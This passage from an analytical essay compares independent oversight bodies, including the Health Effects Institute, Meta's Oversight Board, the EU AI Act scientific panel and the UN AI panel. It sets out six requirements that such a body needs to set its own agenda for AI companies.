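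The best-known test of the arrangement was the dispute over the Six Cities study. Harvard researchers had followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities and reported in 1993 that death rates were about 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after adjusting for smoking and other risks. A larger study using American Cancer Society data also linked fine particles in the air to earlier death. Industry groups disputed the findings and wanted the raw data, which the Harvard team had promised participants it would keep confidential. The EPA, Congress and industry asked the institute to step in, according to DieselNet, a technical information service on diesel engines.

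According to the Health Effects Institute's website, a team under the statistician Daniel Krewski first checked a sample of the original records and recalculated the published results. It then tried other statistical models and tested whether other pollutants, climate or social conditions could explain the deaths. *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society Study*, which the institute published in July 2000, largely confirmed the original findings. The team also found that pollution seemed to do less harm to people with more education, and that sulphur dioxide was associated with mortality as well, so the industry's doubts had led to some new knowledge.

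Industry had helped put this question on the agenda and got an answer it presumably did not want. Demanding that a study be rechecked can also be a way to delay regulation, and tobacco companies had responded to Hirayama's research by producing a rival study. Here, however, the car makers could not pick the investigators or keep the results private.

The institute has since funded other research whose findings could be expensive for its sponsors. It paid three teams to look for health effects at very low levels of pollution among 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes a study which found that national limits on exhaust had probably helped reduce adverse birth outcomes, while local measures against congestion had made little difference.

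These examples are good evidence that the institute's findings are independent. The evidence that its agenda is independent is weaker, because nobody seems to have compared its research subjects with those of scientists who take no money from car makers. Joint funding also doesn't help with subjects that neither the government nor the car makers want to study.

### Keeping tobacco companies out of policymaking

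Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect their tobacco control policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry", in accordance with national law. The requirement does not cover research. The treaty has more than 180 parties. The United States signed it but never ratified it.

Tobacco-control guidelines from 2008 start from the premise that the industry's interests and public health are in irreconcilable conflict. They say officials should meet tobacco companies only when regulating them requires it, and should do so openly. Governments should also reject partnerships and voluntary codes, keep industry employees off any body that sets tobacco policy, give the companies no special incentives, and hold state-owned tobacco companies to the same rules. A government that followed these guidelines could not give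 a tobacco company's ethics council a formal part in writing its tobacco laws.

Compliance has been patchy, partly because the guidelines are not binding and the treaty has no penalties. Campaign groups publish a Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, whose 2023 edition covered 90 countries and found interference in all of them. Brunei had the best score and the Dominican Republic the worst. Because the scores depend on how campaigners interpret public evidence, they are better evidence that interference persists than of how much there is.

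In December 2023 the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, criticised the European Commission for failing to ensure that all its departments were open about their meetings with tobacco lobbyists. An obvious weakness of a rule about access is that a company can try trade or tax officials if health officials refuse to meet it.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up its Oversight Board to review decisions about what people may post. According to the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), its 20 members make binding rulings on individual posts, and Meta must respond to their policy recommendations. Axon's board and OpenAI's council could not make binding rulings or require the companies to respond to their recommendations.

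Meta pays for the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take the money back after an unwelcome ruling. But Meta appoints the trustees, who manage the separate company that contracts with the members. Meta also helped choose the first members, though a committee of the board now proposes new ones. Members serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice.

By May 2026 Meta had agreed to add enough money to keep the board running through 2028, its co-chair announced (Carozza, *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*). Meta still decides whether to pay for 2029, which could make members more cautious as the date approaches. The board showed little sign of caution in the following months. In September it said Meta's rules for AI deepfakes were "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026). In October its co-chairs issued a public statement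 about Meta's handling of an Instagram account called "No Kings" and of elections in Brazil and elsewhere (Oversight Board, 2026).

Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of the board, count more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. By the board's count, Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part. This figure does not measure how much Meta conceded, since a board can raise its success rate by asking for less. At least some of the changes are concrete. Turner (2026) reports for Meta, in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, that the company now gives users more specific notices when it removes a post after a government report.

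The board's cases come from users' appeals and Meta's referrals, and this has affected its agenda. A dispute over one post makes a more vivid story than the rules for closing accounts, even though losing an account can matter a great deal to its user. Turner reports that the board will review Meta's approach to disabling accounts for the first time, about five years after the board began work. A system built around single cases may therefore favour vivid subjects even if nobody at the company wants it to.

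Meta can also make large changes before asking the board for advice. In January 2025 it announced that it would end its outside fact-checking programme in the United States, as part of a set of changes that the board later criticised as hasty. The replacement, Community Notes, lets users add context to each other's posts. Meta later asked the board how to extend it to other countries.

### The letter to AI developers

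The Oversight Board has been trying to extend its influence beyond Meta, according to Bell's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (2026). Its July 2026 study examined whether AI models restrict political speech, a question outside its casework for Meta.

On 1 October the board published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). According to Sina Finance's *Meta 监督委员会致 AI 企业公开信称* (2026), the letter argued that an oversight body needs a diverse membership, cannot work in isolation and must be independent of the companies it oversees. Days earlier, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) had reported that both companies were calling for external checks while developing private oversight systems. The board has an interest in promoting independent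 oversight, since AI companies could become its next clients, but its advice may still be sound.

Yoshino and Lemos had already proposed a more detailed design in July. They want irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, members who can be removed only for cause, published reasons for decisions and a public response from the company. They judged Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust by similar standards. Directors appointed by the trust hold a majority on the company's board, but Yoshino and Lemos complained that the trust's governing agreement was not public, that trustees served only one-year terms and that shareholders could override them. Anthropic later described the structure in more detail in its October filing to go public.

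The trust has a stronger legal position than the Oversight Board because it holds a special class of shares that lets it elect directors. The Oversight Board relies on a contract, and a company that breaks a contract usually has to pay compensation rather than do what it promised. But the trust works almost entirely in private, so it can hardly affect which risks the public thinks about. The Oversight Board has far more opportunity to set an agenda, even though it has less power over its company.

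### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel to help enforce its rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows members to begin work on their own initiative at any time, including work on a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a risk across the EU.

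An alert needs a simple majority, which is 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, then has two weeks to decide whether to act or close the alert. If it acts, the Commission can demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model or request changes, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains.

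The panel cannot demand documents itself. The member leading a task needs the support of a third of the panel to ask for them, and the AI Office may still refuse a request it considers unnecessary or disproportionate. It must give reasons for refusing, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert. The regulation provides pay only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so members who spend weeks preparing an alert on their own initiative would apparently do so unpaid, which does little to encourage such work.

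Members of the scientific panel may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, during their two-year term. The Irish civil liberties group ICCL had urged the Commission in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) to eliminate conflicts of interest instead of trying to manage them, and suggested that experts with conflicts could join the separate Advisory Forum, where industry has a voice. The rule does not exclude people with past ties to AI providers, who may be sympathetic to their old colleagues but also know what to ask them. The panel includes two former OpenAI employees, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton.

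The panel is independent of industry, but it still focuses on frontier risks rather than mundane failures. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the panel's expertise includes cyberattacks, misuse and systemic risks that emerge from the models themselves. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models and on AI systems that improve themselves. Much of this focus comes from the AI Act, so discussion of frontier risk is not always a sign of company influence. The Commission's page listed no qualified alerts when it was last updated on 5 November, so the panel's most important power, issuing these alerts, seems untested.

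### The European ethics group

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies advises the European Commission on a much wider range of subjects, from AI to the green transition. Under *Commission Decision (EU) 2021/156* (2021), it too can propose work on its own initiative, but the responsible Commission department must agree to the proposal and approve the group's work programme. The group has more freedom once a subject is on the programme. It publishes its opinions, and members who disagree can attach their reasons.

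The Commission therefore has more control over the group's questions than over its answers. The group has still addressed AI. In November 2026, it and the EU's chief scientific advisers called for Europe to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them and to learn from incidents and near misses, in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's statement *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. But if an official discouraged a subject early on, there might be no evidence of it, which is the usual problem with non-decisions.

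### The UN panel and its donors

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Panel members must disclose their interests and serve in a personal capacity.

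Unlike the EU's panel, the UN's AI panel includes current employees of AI companies. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* names Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. Two members out of 40 cannot control the panel, and they may correct mistakes that outsiders would miss. Still, having an outside body choose the members does not guarantee that none of them work for AI companies.

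The panel writes an annual report and can issue briefs on any subject except military uses of AI. It published its preliminary report in July 2026. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained that the report emphasised catastrophic risk and covered inequality and the widespread harms of existing systems much less thoroughly. They noted that these priorities matched the research of some of the panel's most prominent members. They did not question those members' integrity, but they wanted the panel to explain how it had ranked the topics. Critics make much the same complaint about industry forums, although no company convened this panel.

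Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that the panel's definition of AI avoids mentioning the people who develop and train the models. He worried that governments would copy the definition into their own policies. He acknowledged that the panel's report elsewhere calls "design and deployment decisions" the main drivers of harm, which strongly supports studying mundane failures.

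Some of the panel's difficulties come from its founding resolution. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that the resolution did not specify how the panel should adopt its rules of procedure. The UN's panels on climate and biodiversity leave such rules, including those on conflicts of interest, to an assembly of governments. The article also says that governments did not want the UN's digital technology office to run the secretariat. According to the UN, the office and its head coordinate the secretariat, but the office does not direct the science or approve the findings.

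Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund have paid for the panel's work. In July, Tucker and colleagues found no published amounts or conditions for this funding, and no declarations of individual members' interests. They wrote that this was "not evidence of capture", but that naming a donor does not show how the panel manages that donor's influence.

On 25 September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN does not seem to have published its side of the exchange with Byline Times, so the acknowledgement rests on the outlet's account. It may also mean less than the headline suggests, because the UN's rules already assumed that members would have interests that "could create a conflict of interest"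 and required them to disclose these. An official could confirm that conflicts existed without conceding that they had affected the report.

A tie to someone who invested in Anthropic is weaker than a job at Anthropic. To judge how much it matters, readers would have to see the members' declarations and the terms of the donations. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database, as Tucker and colleagues note. If the UN had done the same in February, readers could have checked the story themselves.

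### Six requirements

These cases suggest six things that a body needs if it is to set its own agenda and have some effect.

The first design is own-initiative power, which lets a body start work without being asked. A body that has to wait for a request can examine only what someone else is willing to have examined. The ethics group's rules show that the right to propose a subject is much weaker than the right to start work on it, and the EU panel's pay rules show that a body may need a budget to use even the right to start.

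A forum's funding has to continue even when the forum disagrees with its sponsor, so a trust or a multi-year grant is better than an annual payment that the sponsor can quietly stop. People outside the firm also need to choose the members, especially at the beginning, as the collapse of Google's council over its first appointments showed. A separate committee can choose the first members, who can then choose their successors. The firm should not be able to remove a member for reaching a conclusion it dislikes.

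Access to incident data is the requirement most relevant to mundane failures. A body that learns about failures from newspapers will tend to study the ones journalists find interesting. It needs reports of near misses and repeated small faults, and it should be able to hear from employees, since a company can leave things out of its own account. Tucker and colleagues criticised the UN panel for relying heavily on tests that developers run on their own products, after it had warned about such tests.

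If a body is not free to publish, its warnings may reach the public only through a leak, as those of OpenAI's council did. The last requirement is that the firm must answer the body. The firm can still refuse to act, but it has to do so on the record, where journalists and regulators can follow up.

| | Health Effects Institute | Oversight Board | EU scientific panel | European ethics group | UN panel |
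|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-initiative power | Partly: within a plan that sponsors influence | Partly: free to publish studies, but rulings need a case | Yes, though apparently unpaid | Partly: Commission must agree | Yes, except on military uses |
| Secure funding | Partly: renewed every five years | Yes, through 2028 | Partly: depends on the Commission | Partly: depends on the Commission | Unclear: amounts and terms unpublished |
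| Member selection outside the firm | Partly: sponsors agree on the board, which picks the committees | Mostly: Meta helped choose the first members | Yes | Yes | Yes, but some members work for firms |
| Access to incident data | Yes, to the data behind its studies | Partly: Meta answers questions about cases | Partly: AI Office may refuse | No special access | No special access |
| Freedom to publish | Yes | Yes | Mostly: exceptions for confidential material | Yes, for opinions | Yes |
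| Duty on the firm to answer | No | Yes | Only if the Commission makes the demand | No | No |

None of the five meets every requirement. The most useful improvement would probably be to let the EU panel demand incident reports directly and publish the AI Office's reasons for closing an alert, since the panel already has the widest powers to start an inquiry. The Oversight Board would probably benefit most from a right to review a policy without waiting for a case or a request from Meta.

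### Expertise and exclusion

Companies can supply evidence without choosing the question. This matters because the most practical objection to independent agenda-setting is that companies have the expertise and the data. Nobody outside OpenAI, for example, could have known how often its age prediction software mistook children for adults. The Health Effects Institute has full access to the data behind its studies, but its sponsors have no part in reviewing those studies. The EU's panel can hold hearings with interested groups, including companies, and must publish who took part and what it concluded.

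Excluding companies altogether would shut out useful comments. Even the tobacco industry's comments helped improve the EPA's report on secondhand smoke. The strict approach of Article 5.3 also makes more sense for cigarettes, which harm people when used as intended, than for AI, which has many beneficial uses. A ban on contact with AI companies would make it harder to learn about a dangerous fault before it hurts someone. Keeping their employees off the body that sets the agenda is a more modest step, and the Commission still filled 60 places under such a rule.

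### Governments and donors

Governments have agendas too, and a company that treated its own ethics council as the EPA treated the US National Academies would face accusations of ethics washing. In autumn 2025 the agency cancelled its contract with the Academies for a project on cumulative impacts, the combined effects of pollution and other burdens on a community. According to a press release from NYU Law (2026), whose authors were campaigning over the cancellation, the EPA gave no public explanation, left the report in pre-publication form and ended plans for public consultation.

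The Health Effects Institute published its own guide to assessing cumulative exposures the same year, and expects to use it to study data centres. This supports having several bodies with different sponsors, since one can take up a subject that another has dropped. An article in Just Security argues for a similar mix of oversight boards, campaign groups, academic laboratories and user councils. The drawbacks are some duplication and the risk that a company will cite whichever body judges it most favourably.

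Philanthropists can fill some of the funding gaps, but the dispute over the UN's panel shows that their money raises the same questions as a company's. They may have made their money in the technology industry, and they have their own views about which risks matter. Tucker and colleagues recommend that the UN's panel pool donations, which would make it harder for one donor to influence a particular report.

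The institute's own funding is less secure than its long history suggests. The EPA gave it $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (EPA, 2019). In 2025 the agency broke up its research office (E&E News, *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence*), which the institute's *HEI Sponsors* lists among its supporters. There is no sign that the institute has lost its grant. If it did, it would have to replace the money or depend mainly on car makers, which its founders designed it to avoid.
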